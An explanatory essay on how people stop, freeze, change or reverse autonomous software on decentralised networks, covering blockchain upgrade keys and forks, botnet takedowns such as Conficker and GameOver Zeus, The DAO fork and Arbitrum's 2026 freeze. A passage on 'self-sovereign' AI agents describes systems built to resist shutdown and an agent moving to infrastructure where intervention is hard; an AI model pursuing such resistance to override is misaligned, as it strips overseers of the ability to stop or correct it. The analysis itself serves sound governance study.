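# Whether people can still intervene in decentralised networks that run autonomous software

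## What it means to be able to intervene

In a decentralised network, the computers belong to many independent parties, none of whom can direct the whole network alone. Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest public blockchains, are the best-known examples. Such networks often run autonomous software, which acts without a person approving each step. The term covers both a program of a few dozen lines that pays out money under fixed conditions and an AI agent that works out its own next step.

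When software goes wrong, people usually turn to whoever runs the machine. If a program on a rented server starts emptying bank accounts, the cloud company that owns the server can shut it down, and a court can order the company to do so. On a network of thousands of machines with different owners, there may be no such company. Each owner can unplug one machine, but the program keeps running on the rest. Whether anyone can still stop it depends on how the people who built the program and the underlying network set up control over them.

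People override a running system when they stop, change or reverse what it was programmed to do. An override takes four forms, and a cloud company can carry out all of them on its own machines. The company can stop a program by shutting down the server, freeze part of it (for instance, by suspending one account while everything else runs), change it by installing a new version, or reverse what it did by restoring yesterday's backup. Stopping and freezing only keep the harm from growing, and a new version only keeps it from happening again. Anyone who has lost money needs a reversal, which usually works only if somebody froze the money first. On a decentralised network, different people often hold these powers, and there may be some that nobody holds.

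### How a blockchain runs a program

A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, compare it to a public bulletin board that people can add to but not erase. The messages on the board are transactions, such as an instruction to move ten coins from one account to another. The computers in the network are called nodes, and the nodes that help decide which transactions the blockchain accepts are called validators. Every validator processes every transaction itself, so switching one off leaves the record and its programs intact on all the others.

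An account is controlled with a private key, a secret number that the owner uses to sign transactions. The network accepts a transfer only if it is signed with that key, and no bank clerk can reset the key. A thief who copies it can take the money. A court can seize the money only if it has the key or gets help from people who can change how the network behaves.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written whenever somebody calls it. Its code stays fixed once it is on the chain, but the Ethereum project's own guide, *Upgrading smart contracts*, mostly describes ways around this rule. The popular one uses two contracts. Users deal with a "proxy", which holds the data, the money and the address of a second contract containing the instructions. When a user calls the proxy, it runs those instructions on its own data. Whoever holds the upgrade key, which can be one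 key or a set of keys, can replace the stored address with that of a contract containing new instructions. The program then behaves differently from the next call onwards, although the code of both original contracts is unchanged. Holders of the upgrade key can often pause the contract as well.

Many contracts that are nominally unchangeable can be changed in practice. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) counted 83,085 contracts on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain whose controllers had replaced the instructions in broadly this way. Builders can restrict the key holders by requiring several signatures, a vote, or a waiting period during which users who dislike the change can withdraw their money. The waiting period also delays urgent repairs.

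People can also change the software of the blockchain that the contracts run on. A fork changes a blockchain's rules or history for those who adopt the new software. *Governance of Permissionless Blockchain Networks* (Seira, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a note by staff of the US Federal Reserve, describes the drastic kind, the "hard fork", as a choice between updating and leaving, because nodes with the old software can no longer interact with nodes that have the new. If enough operators refuse the update, the old version may end up as the main network. According to the Ethereum project's *Introduction to Ethereum governance*, developers cannot force anyone to install an update, and users can leave a chain whose operators have installed it.

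### One party, many parties, or only a court

An upgrade key held by one person and a fork that thousands of operators must install are both means of override, but they are very different powers. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) sorts real interventions by who can trigger them: a fixed set of key holders, a council with limited emergency powers, or a collective process such as a vote of token holders or an agreed fork. The paper collects 705 exploits and failures from 2016 to 2026 and examines 52 interventions closely.

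| Who triggers the override | Cases | Time to contain the incident | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | about 30 minutes (median) | 38.0% |
| Council or committee | 9 | about 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote or community process | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% |

The ordering by speed is unsurprising, since the faster methods require reaching fewer people. The last column is weak evidence for voting, because the bottom row has only five cases, and in some of them the vote came after somebody else had already secured the money.

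The May 2025 theft from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, is one of these. The thief took about $220 million. Sui's validators then refused to process transactions from two of the thief's addresses, which trapped $162 million. This kept the money recoverable until a vote, with 90.9% of the stake in favour, authorised a software change that moved it out so it could be returned. Elem and Talmon score the case at 73%, roughly the trapped share of the theft.

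Elem and Talmon measure the thirty minutes in the top row from the first credible alert, so the figure excludes the time before anyone notices an attack. In March 2022, thieves took $625 million from Ronin, a bridge (a service that moves assets between blockchains), and nobody detected the theft for six days.

Legal authority is separate from both sorts of technical power. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) borrows a distinction between authority and control from the political scientist Stephen Krasner. Authority is a right to act that others recognise. Control is the ability to bring something about, with or without that right, if necessary by force or technical means. A court has authority over a developer who lives in its jurisdiction and can order that developer to shut down a smart contract. If the developer kept no upgrade key, the order is still valid, but the contract keeps running.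 The paper attributes such failures to "architectural impossibility" rather than defiance.

Someone can also have control without authority, as a thief with a stolen upgrade key does. When a known company holds the key, the authorities know whom to contact, even if the surrounding network is decentralised. Tether issues USDT, a token meant to stay worth one dollar, which circulates on blockchains that Tether does not run. In January 2026, the company used a control in the token's contract to freeze $182 million of USDT in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

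### Autonomy and resistance to override

Hu and Rong's most useful contribution is to distinguish a system's autonomy from its resistance to override. They define autonomy as the degree to which a system operates without continuous human direction. Resistance to override, which they call "infrastructural hardness", is how hard it is for any single party to stop or change the system. They locate it in the machines and networks underneath a program, whatever the program can do, whereas people who worry about unstoppable software tend to picture very capable software.

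A system can be very hard to stop even if it has little ability to make decisions, and vice versa. For example, a smart contract that holds a deposit and releases it to a named account on or after a fixed date makes no judgements and needs only a few lines of code. But if its author left out any upgrade key or pause function, nobody can alter it alone, and stopping the payment would take something like a fork or a refusal by the validators. An AI agent that writes software, trades and negotiates by email is far more capable, but if it runs on one rented server, the hosting company can end it with a single command. Self-sovereign agents, which are AI agents that hold their own keys and pay for their own computing, are an attempt to build systems that are both capable and hard to stop.

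Capability and resistance are not fully separate, though. Hu and Rong treat resistance as depending on where a program runs, but an agent with enough skill and money might rent machines elsewhere and move from a place where intervention is easy to one where it is hard.

The word "single" in the definition also matters, because a system that no one party can stop may still stop when twenty parties agree. Hu and Rong accept this near the end of their paper, where they list coordinated action by validators and communities as a subject for research. Earlier, however, they write that a validator cannot selectively censor particular contracts without breaking the protocol's rules, which is not true of all blockchains. Sui's validators used a configurable blocking list to censor two addresses. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains in which the exchange Bybit found that 16 had working functions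 for freezing funds and another 19 could add them with fairly small changes. At least one project on Bybit's list, VeChain, disputed the description and said that its blocklist rested on a community vote and not on an administrator's key, but it did not deny that the power to block exists.

### The layers beneath a program

Hu and Rong divide the sources of resistance to override into six layers. Their list runs from the bottom layer up and describes an AI agent at the extreme end of decentralisation.

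| Layer | What it consists of | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Undersea cables, land lines, data centres, wireless links | Telecommunications companies, under national law |
| Internet protocol | The rules by which data finds its way between networks | Internet providers; standards bodies write the rules |
| Blockchain | The shared record and its smart contracts | Validators |
| Hardware market | Schemes that match computing jobs with privately owned machines and pay the owners in tokens | The machines' owners |
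| Enclave | A sealed part of a processor whose contents the computer's owner cannot read or alter | The machine's owner hosts it; the chip maker designed it |
| Agent | The model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), its memory and its private keys | Possibly nobody |

Most systems need fewer layers than this. An ordinary smart contract makes do with the bottom three.

Hu and Rong name six properties that affect how hard a layer is to override. The first is how many computers do the work and how widely they are spread. The second is who holds the keys, since an agent that alone controls its keys has no administrator whom a court could pressure. The third is whether changing the rules takes wide agreement or only one signature. The fourth is whether the system has enough money, from enough sources, to survive losing any one of them. The fifth is whether the code is fixed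 after release or can be replaced through a proxy. The sixth is path dependency, the extent to which old choices rule out new ones, as when thousands of other programs rely on a contract staying at its present address. Hu and Rong don't weight these properties or offer a way to score them, so calling a layer "hard" or "soft" is a judgement, though often an easy one.

A program depends on every layer beneath it. As Hu and Rong note, it gains protection from each layer but remains exposed to failure at any of them. Someone who wants to stop the program may therefore need only one weak layer, unless the program can replace the part that fails. Internet traffic takes another route when a cable fails, and a computing job can move to another machine when an owner shuts one down. (An enclave hides its contents from the machine's owner, but the owner can still turn the machine off.) A smart contract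 cannot move itself and its money to another blockchain in this way.

The choice of layer also determines who else is affected. Pausing a contract affects its users, while halting the blockchain affects everyone on it. In October 2022, BNB Chain's validators stopped the whole network to contain a $570 million theft from its bridge. Cutting off a region's internet access would work against many programs, but few people would call it a success because everyone else in the region would lose access too.

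### Comparing one case with another

Five facts make it possible to compare a network of infected computers with a theft of cryptocurrency or a runaway AI agent: who could act, what they could do, how long it took, how much of the harm they undid, and who else felt the effects. Elem and Talmon build a cost model from similar quantities. For an emergency arrangement $m$, and possible incidents $h$ that each have some probability, they write

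$$\text{ExpectedCost}(m) = \text{CentralizationCost}(m) + \sum_{h} \Pr[h]\,\bigl(\text{Time}(m)\cdot\text{DamageRate}(h) + \text{BlastRate}(m)\bigr)$$

The first term is the burden that having a privileged party places on users, even in years when nothing goes wrong. The terms inside the brackets are the damage that builds up until somebody contains the incident and the disruption that the intervention causes to bystanders. Suppose a flaw leaks $100,000 a minute. Key holders who act in half an hour limit the loss to $3 million, whereas a vote that takes three days lets it reach $432 million.

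Real thefts seldom drain money at a steady rate. Some attacks start and finish within a single block of transactions, before anyone could respond, and the task is then to catch the money before it moves out of reach. Elem and Talmon's treatment of bystanders is also doubtful. They count disruption as a one-time shock because a three-hour pause does not reach three times as many people as a one-hour pause. That is true, but a longer pause does more harm to the people it reaches, such as those who need to make a payment during a week-long halt. They acknowledge that these terms are aids to thinking and that a designer can't estimate them with much confidence. Keeping the five facts separate avoids the need to put numbers on them.

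A theft in November 2025 shows that people may be able to intervene in some parts of a system but not in others. The thief exploited a flaw in Balancer, a set of smart contracts through which people trade tokens from shared pools. Balancer's designers had set the pause function in its older pools to expire so that the contracts would eventually become unchangeable. In the pools where it had expired, nobody could intervene and the theft went through. In newer pools, where the same kind of function still worked, the Balancer team contained the loss by pausing trading after a monitoring firm raised the alarm.

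On the Sonic blockchain, the company behind the network froze the suspected thief's addresses within two hours, but 78.5% of the funds there still escaped. Acting quickly was not enough, because the freeze blocked direct transfers but still let the thief sign a permission for an unfrozen address to collect the tokens.

The intervention on Gnosis Chain was slower but more successful. The board that governs its bridge halted outflows of several major tokens, which also delayed customers who had nothing to do with the theft. About thirty days later, the community adopted a hard fork that recovered a reported $9.4 million.

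StakeWise, which issues tokens that represent invested cryptocurrency, had the most precise tool. Its core team was only one of seven parties that shared an emergency key. They destroyed the stolen tokens in the thief's wallet and issued the same amount to an address under community control. This recovered $20.7 million without disturbing other users. The team later started a vote to give up this power, so this account of who could act may be accurate only for the date of the theft.

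## Conficker and GameOver Zeus: malicious software spread over other people's computers

The people who recovered money from the Balancer theft used powers built into the system, but people who fight botnets have no such powers. A botnet is a network of computers infected with malicious software that lets someone control them remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. It may include millions of computers in nearly every country. Security companies, internet bodies and police forces have been fighting botnets since before 2008, which makes this the longest record of people trying to override autonomous software on scattered machines.

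A botnet's machines have many owners but take orders from one operator, so in that respect it is less decentralised than a blockchain. The software often spreads by itself and then waits for instructions, such as to send spam or flood a website with traffic. Defenders can therefore attack either the link to the operator or the software on each machine, and they have had far more success against the link.

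In the simpler kind of botnet, every infected computer takes orders from a central server, so seizing that server stops the operator from sending commands. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* explains that infected computers in a peer-to-peer botnet share commands directly with each other. Seizing even a thousand of them doesn't stop the rest from communicating.

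Even a central server can be a weak control point (a place where one party or a small group can stop or change a system). In late 2008 the authorities took down the command servers of Srizbi, one of the largest spam botnets. The security firm FireEye then registered the domain names that the operators could have used to recover their machines. This kept the operators out for about two weeks, until the money ran short and they regained control. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, treats this failure as the trial run for a much larger effort.

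### Conficker and the control of domain names

Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw it exploited. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. A year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million computers were infected with one of the early versions. The range is wide partly because defenders count internet addresses, and a whole office can share one address while a single laptop may use several in a week.

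The operator reached these computers through domain names. A name such as example.org still leads to a server if the server's numerical address changes. A registry keeps the list of names for each ending, such as .org, and a body called ICANN coordinates the system worldwide. Earlier botnets relied on a few dozen fixed names, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker calculated a new list of names every day and tried them. The operator had to register only one of them and leave instructions there.

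Researchers soon worked out the calculation, so they could produce the lists for the days ahead and register the names first. This kept the operator out, but the defenders still could not send their own orders, such as one to delete the worm, because the operator had used encryption to prevent anyone else from taking over the machines.

| Version | First seen | Names on each day's list | Domain endings | What defenders did |
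|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 | Several researchers registered names by hand, one at a time |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 | A coalition blocked each day's names in advance |
| C | Late February 2009 | 50,000 | More than 100 | The coalition asked the registries of over 100 countries for help |

The coalition, which became known as the Conficker Working Group, came together in late January and early February 2009. Microsoft asked Neustar, the registry for .biz, to block domain names, and Neustar asked ICANN to waive its registration fees. ICANN agreed, though it had never had such a request before. The waiver removed much of the cost that had defeated FireEye. Three companies (Neustar, VeriSign and Afilias) managed all five domain endings that version A used, so most of the people whose consent mattered could meet at a single conference in Atlanta. The Chinese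 registry also agreed quickly. By 12 February the group had registered every name that Conficker would try in the next ten days. It pointed the names at "sinkholes", servers that record connections from infected machines and send back no commands.

The operator responded with version C, which added domain endings that mostly belonged to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade those countries' registries to help before version C began trying its names on 1 April. The great majority cooperated. A few replied that blocking names in this way would break domestic rules. Some wanted a court order before acting on names that were already registered, and one accused ICANN of threatening it.

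These objections had some merit. The registries let the group's volunteers use their control over domain names, but no court or government had given the volunteers authority over names that belonged to other people. The Rendon Group concedes that some might question the arrangement but defends it as essential to containing the botnet.

Conficker and the effort to stop it affected bystanders. Conficker's calculation sometimes produced a name that belonged to a real business. One was a Southwest Airlines address that millions of infected computers were due to contact on 13 March, and the airline redirected it to a sinkhole in time. The group also took a few legitimate websites offline by mistake and restored them when the owners complained. Some analysts say the Chinese authorities took over names that already had owners without checking them first.

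A list of 250 names a day comes to more than 91,000 a year, and failing to block even one could give the operator a way back in. In March 2009 the group failed to register two names, mostly through human error, and infected computers used them to fetch version C. Nearly a million machines moved to the new version in all.

The defenders had 200 times as many names to block, and their task looked nearly hopeless. However, each machine with version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day. If it chose them at random, only about one machine in a hundred would have tried a name the defenders missed. Although they were more likely to miss a name among so many, each miss would have done less harm.

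The defenders had blocked all the domain names by 1 April, and nothing happened that day. But computers with version C could also pass updates to each other, and a week later the operator used this route to spread version E, which tried to frighten people into paying for fake antivirus software. The registries could not stop these updates. Version E was programmed to remove itself on 3 May, and the Rendon Group found no later attempt by the operator to update or instruct any of the machines.

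All but one of the Working Group members interviewed for the study called their effort a success, or a qualified one, at slowing the worm and preventing a major attack, though they were judging their own work. There is good evidence that blocking the domain names kept millions of machines infected with the early versions out of the operator's reach, but it is much less clear that this averted a disaster. The publicity may have scared the operator off, or the operator may never have planned anything worse than selling fake software. Interviewees thought that a truly determined operator would have found a mistake and exploited it.

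### Cut off from the operator but still infected

Cutting off the operator did not stop the worm from copying itself. In May 2009, after the operator's last known act, the security firm Symantec estimated that Conficker was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, although some of these were reinfections. Microsoft had released a removal tool in January, but it didn't reach people who never updated their computers, who were the most likely to have the worm. Some members of the Working Group called the cleanup an "absolute failure" or said they had "barely even touched" it. Others thought nobody could have cleaned every machine.

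The defenders' success also committed them to indefinite work, because registries had to keep blocking new domain names for as long as infected machines kept trying them. In February 2009, members began asking how the effort would end, but they never settled the question. Most national registries promised to continue until the end of that year, and some later stopped blocking version C's names, partly because of the cost. When members were asked what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, they most often said to prepare for a longer fight.

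Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used years of sinkhole records to measure the cleanup and test whether national anti-botnet centres, which several countries had set up to help people clean their computers, made a difference. Nearly a million machines still carried the worm six years after defenders had taken over its domain names, although its operator had abandoned the botnet by then. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* separately counted more than 700,000 infected internet addresses nearly seven years after the outbreak.

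In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year, a rate that halves the number in about a year and a half. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some of the decline may have come from people upgrading Windows or replacing old computers rather than from cleanup campaigns. They found no evidence that the national centres had helped. Differences in technological development and in the use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation between countries.

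Conficker may have been an unusually poor test of cleanup campaigns, so this does not prove that they are useless. Asghari and colleagues note that some internet providers may have judged a botnet without an operator too small a threat to be worth cleaning up. If so, cutting off the operator made removal less likely by making it less urgent.

The machines that remained infected were a risk to their owners and to others. A computer that has carried Conficker for six years probably lacks other security updates too, and The Register (2015) reported that about 284,000 of the Conficker machines also had GameOver Zeus.

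### GameOver Zeus: a court order, then a weekend

GameOver Zeus appeared around September 2011. It captured people's banking passwords, which criminals used to send money to accounts abroad. In June 2014, the Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* cited estimates of 500,000 to one million infected computers, about a quarter of them in the United States. The FBI estimated the losses at more than $100 million. The botnet also distributed Cryptolocker, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded hundreds of dollars to unlock them.

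The infected computers took their commands from each other, so the authorities could not end the botnet by seizing one server. They wanted to redirect requests for instructions from these computers to substitute servers. This time, the Justice Department first obtained civil and criminal orders from a federal court in Pittsburgh authorising the redirection. The orders also let the FBI collect the internet addresses of the computers that contacted the substitute servers, so that other agencies and private companies could help the owners remove the software.

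Law enforcement agencies from more than ten countries then acted together with their partners. The security companies Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike supplied technical help, and other companies that assisted included Neustar and Afilias, two of the registries from the Conficker effort. *Deputy Attorney General James Cole Delivers Remarks at Press Conference* (Cole, 2014) describes the disruption of both GameOver Zeus and Cryptolocker as taking place over a single weekend, but that leaves out the preparation. On 2 June, once the redirection was under way, the Justice Department announced the operation and unsealed charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian whom it accused of helping to run the botnet, though the redirection did not depend on arresting him.

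Cryptolocker was easier to stop because it relied on central command servers. After investigators identified and seized them, the program could no longer encrypt files on newly infected computers.

The court had given the defenders the authority that the Conficker Working Group lacked, but it had limits. The Justice Department stressed that the FBI never looked at the contents of victims' computers or communications. The operation redirected the infected machines' requests but left the malicious software for the owners to remove.

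By July 2014, all or nearly all of the active infected computers were out of the criminals' control and communicated only with the substitute server, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. The number of infected computers had fallen by 31% since late May, so more than two thirds of the machines were still infected.

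GameOver Zeus infections fell by 31% in a matter of weeks, far faster than Conficker's 37% a year. Owners had a stronger reason to act against software that emptied bank accounts, and the operation included a plan for notifying them from the start. But the two figures cover different periods, which somewhat exaggerates the difference. The Conficker figure is an average over years, by the end of which the most careful owners had already cleaned their machines, while the GameOver Zeus figure covers only the first weeks after a widely publicised announcement. The GameOver Zeus figure also comes from the department that ran the operation and was reporting to the court on its progress.

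The operation prevented further thefts through the machines it had redirected, but it could not return the money already stolen.

### Takedowns in 2026

Authorities still start with a botnet's servers and domain names when it depends on ones they can seize. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that in March 2026 US investigators seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure behind four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, such as routers and web cameras. Canadian and German authorities acted against the suspected operators at the same time.

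Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet active since 2003, was harder to stop. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had supported efforts since 2017 to find and remove parts of its infrastructure. Europol explained in TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* that disrupting parts of such a network does not necessarily bring down the rest. On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike exploited how the infected computers kept track of each other and cut them off from the operator. In the same operation, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania took action against the domains linked to Sality. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reported that CrowdStrike regarded the takeover as the most complex it had carried out against a botnet.

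The size of this success depends on the figure used. Kapko's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (2026) reported more than 11 million infected devices. According to Europol figures given in The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), the 11 million were internet addresses linked to Sality over its whole life, and the operator had access to at most about one million machines at a time. Martin wrote that the takedown cut off more than 15,000 machines. If these last two figures are comparable, the botnet had already lost over 98% of its peak size before anyone took it from its operator.

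The remaining infected machines still need cleaning. They now contact computers run by CrowdStrike. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that also worked on Conficker, uses information from those contacts to help internet providers find the machines. The work is urgent because Sality can spread through shared files without its operator doing anything, so the number of infected machines falls only if people clean them faster than the software copies itself. The relative speed of cleaning and copying also matters for AI agents that hold their own keys.

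Authorities sometimes remove malicious software themselves. With a court's permission, the Justice Department and the FBI deleted the program PlugX from more than 4,200 computers in the United States. In November 2026, federal authorities removed another program, Gootloader, from more than 100 servers and seized US domain names that criminals had used with it, according to *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026). The authorities blamed Gootloader for ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims in the United States.

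These numbers are small compared with the millions of computers that carried Conficker. Deleting a program means changing a computer whose owner may not know about the operation, and a mistake could damage it. An American court's permission also does not settle what the authorities may do to a computer in Brazil or India, where many of the infections were. A sinkhole avoids most of these difficulties because the infected machines contact it, wherever they are, and the defenders only have to answer in the operator's place.

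## The DAO in 2016 and Arbitrum in 2026: undoing thefts on blockchains

The police and security companies that fought botnets could keep thieves from taking more money, but they couldn't return what had been stolen. On a blockchain, people sometimes can, either by adopting a fork or by using an upgrade key. In 2016, after arguing for five weeks, Ethereum's users adopted a fork that recovered about $50 million but split their network. In 2026, nine people used an upgrade key to freeze $71 million on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. They did this in less than three days, without splitting the network.

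### A fund with no managers

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a set of smart contracts on Ethereum. DAO stands for "decentralised autonomous organisation", now a general term for groups whose members make decisions by voting through smart contracts. The fund had no directors or employees. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance. Volunteers called curators checked the identity of the contractors behind each proposal. The founders reasoned that investors who made the decisions themselves would not have to trust a manager.

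The token sale opened on 30 April 2016 and lasted 28 days. By 21 May the fund had more than 11,000 investors and over $150 million. It ended up with 11.5 million ether, about 14% of all ether in existence.

A dissenting investor could leave by moving their share into a new fund with the same code. The flaw was that The DAO's contract moved the share, then paid any earnings due, and only then set the investor's balance to zero. On Ethereum, a payment to a smart contract makes that contract run, so an investor could receive the payment with a smart contract that immediately triggered another exit. Because the balance had not yet changed, The DAO's contract moved the same share again, and the cycle could repeat many times.

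In late May, a paper advised investors not to finance any projects until programmers had fixed the fund's security problems. A developer pointed out the repeated-call flaw on GitHub, where the code was public, and Peter Vessenes of the Blockchain Foundation wrote about it on 9 June. Three days later Stephan Tual, one of the people behind the fund, announced that the money was safe. Programmers had proposed fixes by 14 June, but the members had to approve them first, and nobody had an upgrade key to install them sooner. On 17 June a thief used the flaw to take 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund.

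The thief could not spend the ether immediately, because the code that allowed the theft put the ether into a new fund, like any departing investor's share, where it had to stay for 28 days. That period ended around 15 July, and the thief would then have needed at least another week to get a payment through the new fund's voting procedure. The 28-day delay existed so that other investors could join a new fund, and it worked as a defence only by luck. Without it, the thief could have sold the ether before anyone had agreed on a response.

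Meanwhile, anyone who understood the flaw could take the remaining ether. Griff Green, The DAO's community manager, organised volunteer programmers who used the thief's method to move it to safety first.

### The vote and the fork

Ethereum's users disagreed about whether to take the money back from the thief. The developers first proposed that miners, who then did the job that validators do now, should refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or the funds that had split from it. This would have frozen the money without returning it. But researchers noticed that a miner would have to run a transaction to find out whether it touched the frozen money, and could not charge for the work if it did. Anyone could have swamped the network with such transactions at no cost. The developers dropped the plan in late June, which left a choice between a hard fork and doing nothing.

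Ethereum's users voted on the fork in mid-July, at short notice, with each ether counting as one vote. The fork won 87% of the vote. A quarter of the votes in favour came from a single address, but without it the fork would still have won about 84%. The low turnout is a more serious problem, because voters held only 5.5% of all ether, and those in favour held less than 5%. Opponents objected to the haste, while supporters presented the result as proof of broad agreement. The vote was not binding, since each operator could still refuse the update.

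The fork took effect on 20 July, at block 1,920,000. At that block only, the new software moved the ether from The DAO and its offshoots into a new contract, where investors could exchange their tokens for ether. Nobody signed these transfers with a private key, so developers called them an "irregular state change".

The fork changed who held the ether from block 1,920,000 onwards. The versions of Ethereum with and without the fork share every earlier block, including those that record the theft. Like many accounts, *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a briefing by the English law firm Travers Smith, describes the fork as rewriting the blockchain's history, which isn't quite right.

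### Why some people kept the old chain

Some operators refused the new software, so the network split in two. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development and owns the trademark, gave the name Ethereum to the changed version. The unchanged one continued as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on each network. The exception was the ether that the fork had moved, which the thief still held on Ethereum Classic.

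The dissenters believed a blockchain is worth having because nobody can alter it, however good the reason. Their slogan was "code is law". Investors had agreed to The DAO's code, and the code allowed what the thief did, so even people who thought him unethical could say he had broken no rule. The dissenters thought the fork took property from one account because its owner was unpopular. They also thought that if Ethereum's users did this once, others with a grievance would ask them to do it again.

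Supporters of the fork, including the Ethereum Foundation, replied that users would not trust a network that could return so much of their money but let a thief keep it. They thought a blockchain's rules should leave room for intervention in extreme cases. This case was extreme because one thief had taken more than 4% of all ether from a fund with thousands of investors.

"Code is law" is a weaker argument against the fork than it appears, because the fork broke no rule of the code. Ethereum's code has never prevented operators from installing different software. The slogan works better as advice to operators about how to use that freedom. It also has little standing in law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in 2017 that The DAO's tokens were securities, and Travers Smith doubts that a court would treat a smart contract as final on the parties' rights, even if the parties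 had wanted that.

The dissenters had a stronger case on consent, because a hurried vote with a 5.5% turnout is weak evidence of what most users wanted. Most people did later follow the changed version, which is better evidence, but the Foundation's support and the familiar name would have drawn many of them there whatever they thought of the fork.

After the split, a transaction sent on one network was often valid on the other too, so a person who spent ether on one could unknowingly spend it on both. Ethereum Classic fixed this only in January 2017. In August 2016, supporters of the fork who called themselves the Robin Hood Group moved 2.9 million of Ethereum Classic's ether, which had come from The DAO, to the exchange Poloniex and tried to sell it. They had converted 14% when Poloniex froze the rest. The exchange returned it at the end of the month, and the group set up a refund contract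 on Ethereum Classic. A company could therefore freeze money that passed through its accounts, even on a network whose supporters rejected intervention on principle.

Ethereum Classic was also easier to attack because it was the smaller of two networks that used the same kind of mining. Anyone who controls over half of such a network's mining power can spend the same coins twice. Attackers double-spent about $1.1 million this way in January 2019 and more than $7 million in August 2020.

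### Arbitrum and the Kelp theft

Arbitrum One is a "layer-2" network: it processes transactions on its own computers and regularly sends a compressed record of them to Ethereum. This makes transactions cheaper, while Ethereum still keeps the final record. According to L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One*, a page on a site that tracks such networks, the company Offchain Labs built the network and the Arbitrum DAO governs it. This DAO, whose members vote with a token called ARB, is unrelated to the 2016 fund.

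Arbitrum depends on several smart contracts on Ethereum, and people can replace the instructions in them. Trail of Bits' *Offchain Labs Upgrade Executor* (2025), a security review of the contracts that carry out these replacements, describes two ways to order one. Arbitrum's DAO can vote for a replacement, and the order then goes through a contract that imposes a waiting period. The Security Council, which has twelve elected members, can also order one without a DAO vote or a waiting period if any nine members agree.

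The theft that led the council to act took place on 18 April 2026. Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its owners have locked up to earn income, and runs a bridge for it. A bridge releases tokens on one blockchain after receiving a message that somebody has locked up or destroyed an equal amount on another. Kelp's bridge used a messaging system from the company LayerZero, and only one verifier had to confirm each message. The thieves got that verifier to confirm a false message and received 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, although nobody had locked up or destroyed an equal amount. LayerZero blamed Kelp for relying on one verifier, and Kelp replied that this was LayerZero's default setting.

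The thieves then pledged the tokens as collateral on Aave and other lending services and borrowed about $236 million in a token that represents ordinary ether. This left the lenders holding rsETH that was no longer fully backed. The thieves moved some of the proceeds to Arbitrum, where they held 30,766 ether in an account whose private key only they had.

### Moving ether without its key

The council explained how it got around this in *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), a post on Arbitrum's governance forum. The method relied on the Inbox, a contract on Ethereum through which people can send transactions to Arbitrum. Normally, a person signs a transaction on Ethereum, the Inbox passes it on with that person's address as the sender, and Arbitrum's computers carry it out as that person's instruction. They don't ask for another signature. The council took three steps:

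1. It replaced the Inbox's instructions with a version that had one extra function, which could send Arbitrum a transaction in the name of any address.
2. It used this function to send a transaction in the name of the thieves' address. The transaction transferred the ether to a new address, which consists of zeros except for the last three characters, "DA0".
3. It restored the Inbox's original instructions.

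The council bundled these steps into an atomic transaction, in which either every step takes effect or none does. Nobody else could use the extra function, because it was gone by the time the transaction ended. Other Arbitrum contributors had written the transaction, and the council members checked it before they signed.

Arbitrum's computers then processed the transfer like any other. Their operators had no new software to install or refuse, so the network did not split. Travers Smith reports that the network never stopped running and that users had no notice of the transfer beyond what they could see on the blockchain. Someone looking for built-in freeze functions, as Bybit did in its scan of 166 blockchains, could miss a power like this because the function that moved the ether existed for only one transaction.

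Sources give different dates for the freeze. The council's post says 11:26 pm Eastern Time on 21 April, but that must be a mistake, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 am that day. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* quotes a statement by Arbitrum that gives the same time on 20 April. That time was already 21 April in Universal Time, which probably explains the confusion.

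Griff Green, who had organised the rescue of The DAO's remaining ether in 2016, was now a member of the Security Council. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) quotes him describing long technical, practical, ethical and political debates and saying "we did not make this decision lightly". The contracts require nine signatures, and a tenth would have changed nothing, so the nine votes out of twelve may not be a sign of a divided council, although Bitcoinist reads them as one. The other three members may have objected, or they may have been unavailable.

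The council said law enforcement had given it information about the thieves' identity. It did not say whether the authorities had asked for the freeze, a question one forum user raised.

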